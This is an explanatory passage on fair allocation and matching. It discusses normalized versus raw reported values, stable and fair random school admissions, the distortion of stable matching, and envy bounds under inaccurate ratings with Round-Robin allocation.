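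When everyone's values must sum to 1, adding an option can lower a person's value for another option that she wants as much as before. For example, if the group adds an option C that the second person likes exactly as much as B, her value for B drops from 1 to 0.5.

Methods without a normalization avoid this by using people's numbers as reported, which gives people a reason to exaggerate. Hugo could get room 1 by saying it was worth 200 to him instead of 40. People can still exaggerate, though less, when their numbers must add up to a fixed total. In the opening example, the first person could report 1 for A and 0 for B and turn a clear defeat into a tie. The distortion bounds don't account for exaggeration, because they measure how much welfare a rule loses when people answer honestly.

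### Goals that need no sum

A group can avoid comparing people's values by choosing a different goal. In school admissions, for example, the goal may be a stable matching, in which no student and school would both prefer each other to what they have. Stability depends only on what each side prefers.

*Stable and Fair Random Allocations in a Two-Sided Discrete-Concave Market* (Imamura and Kawase, 2026) extends this to cases with ties, where a fair system may have to give students a probability of admission instead of a definite place. The paper calls such an allocation stable if no student and school could both gain by shifting a little probability towards each other. It also requires equal treatment for students whom a school ranks equally, within the limits of what the students want. Its main ordinal result is that the stable and fair allocations depend only on the rankings of bundles, so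 the system can find them without asking for any numbers.

Numbers can still matter when the system turns the probabilities into actual places. Suppose a school has two seats and wants a mixed class. Students *a* and *b* are of the same type and *c* is different. One lottery admits {*a*, *c*} or {*b*}, and another admits {*a*, *b*} or {*c*}, with each outcome having probability one half. Every student has a 50 percent chance in both lotteries, but the school prefers the first because its class of two is mixed. The school's ranking is enough to choose here. Imamura and Kawase show that in other cases, the lottery that is best for everyone depends on how large the differences in value are.

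The result also requires a form of substitutability, which excludes pairs of courses that are worth much more together than apart. Even without numerical questions, a student may have to rank tens of thousands of schedules. But if values are additive, rankings of individual partners are enough, including for choosing the lottery.

A group can also use a few numerical answers to choose among outcomes that meet an ordinal goal, such as stability in matching. Many matchings may be stable, and some are worth more in total than others. *The Distortion of Stable Matching* (2026) finds that one query is enough for a distortion of 2, but getting much closer to 1 takes many more.

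Avoiding envy is another goal that needs no common scale, because envy depends only on how each person compares her own bundle with the others. The two sisters who divided 1,000 items needed only comparisons. But if the asker works from ratings, mistakes in them can produce envy that the ratings don't reveal. *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences* (Dang, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies how much envy can arise this way, assuming additive values.

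Their most encouraging result assumes that everyone's true values come from one distribution and all the errors from another. Giving each item to whoever reports the highest value then produces an envy-free allocation with high probability. The person who reports the highest value has probably overstated it, but her true value also tends to be above average. The result holds however noisy the reports are, as long as the true values vary at all. But it requires a common scale, because someone who rates everything 30 points higher than other people do would get far more than her share.

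Dang and colleagues also consider the worst case for true values and errors, up to a known limit. Here they use Round-Robin, in which people take turns and each receives the remaining item she rated highest. They prove that no deterministic method has a better worst-case guarantee. Each person's ratings affect only her own picks, so it doesn't matter if some people rate everything generously.

Errors in the ratings add up over successive picks. Suppose each student receives five courses, each worth between 0 and 100 points, and every rating is within 10 points of the true value. A student who picks later may envy an earlier one by up to 100 points because of the earlier student's first pick. After that, she always picks before the other student's next turn, so her pick has the higher rating and can be worse by at most 20 points. Four such pairs add up to 80 points, so she can envy the other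 student by up to 180 points, compared with 100 if the ratings were exact.

The ratings can also be estimated from comparisons instead of numerical answers. Dang and colleagues do this with the Bradley-Terry model and give the estimates to Round-Robin, which keeps envy within a limit that depends on the largest error in the estimates.
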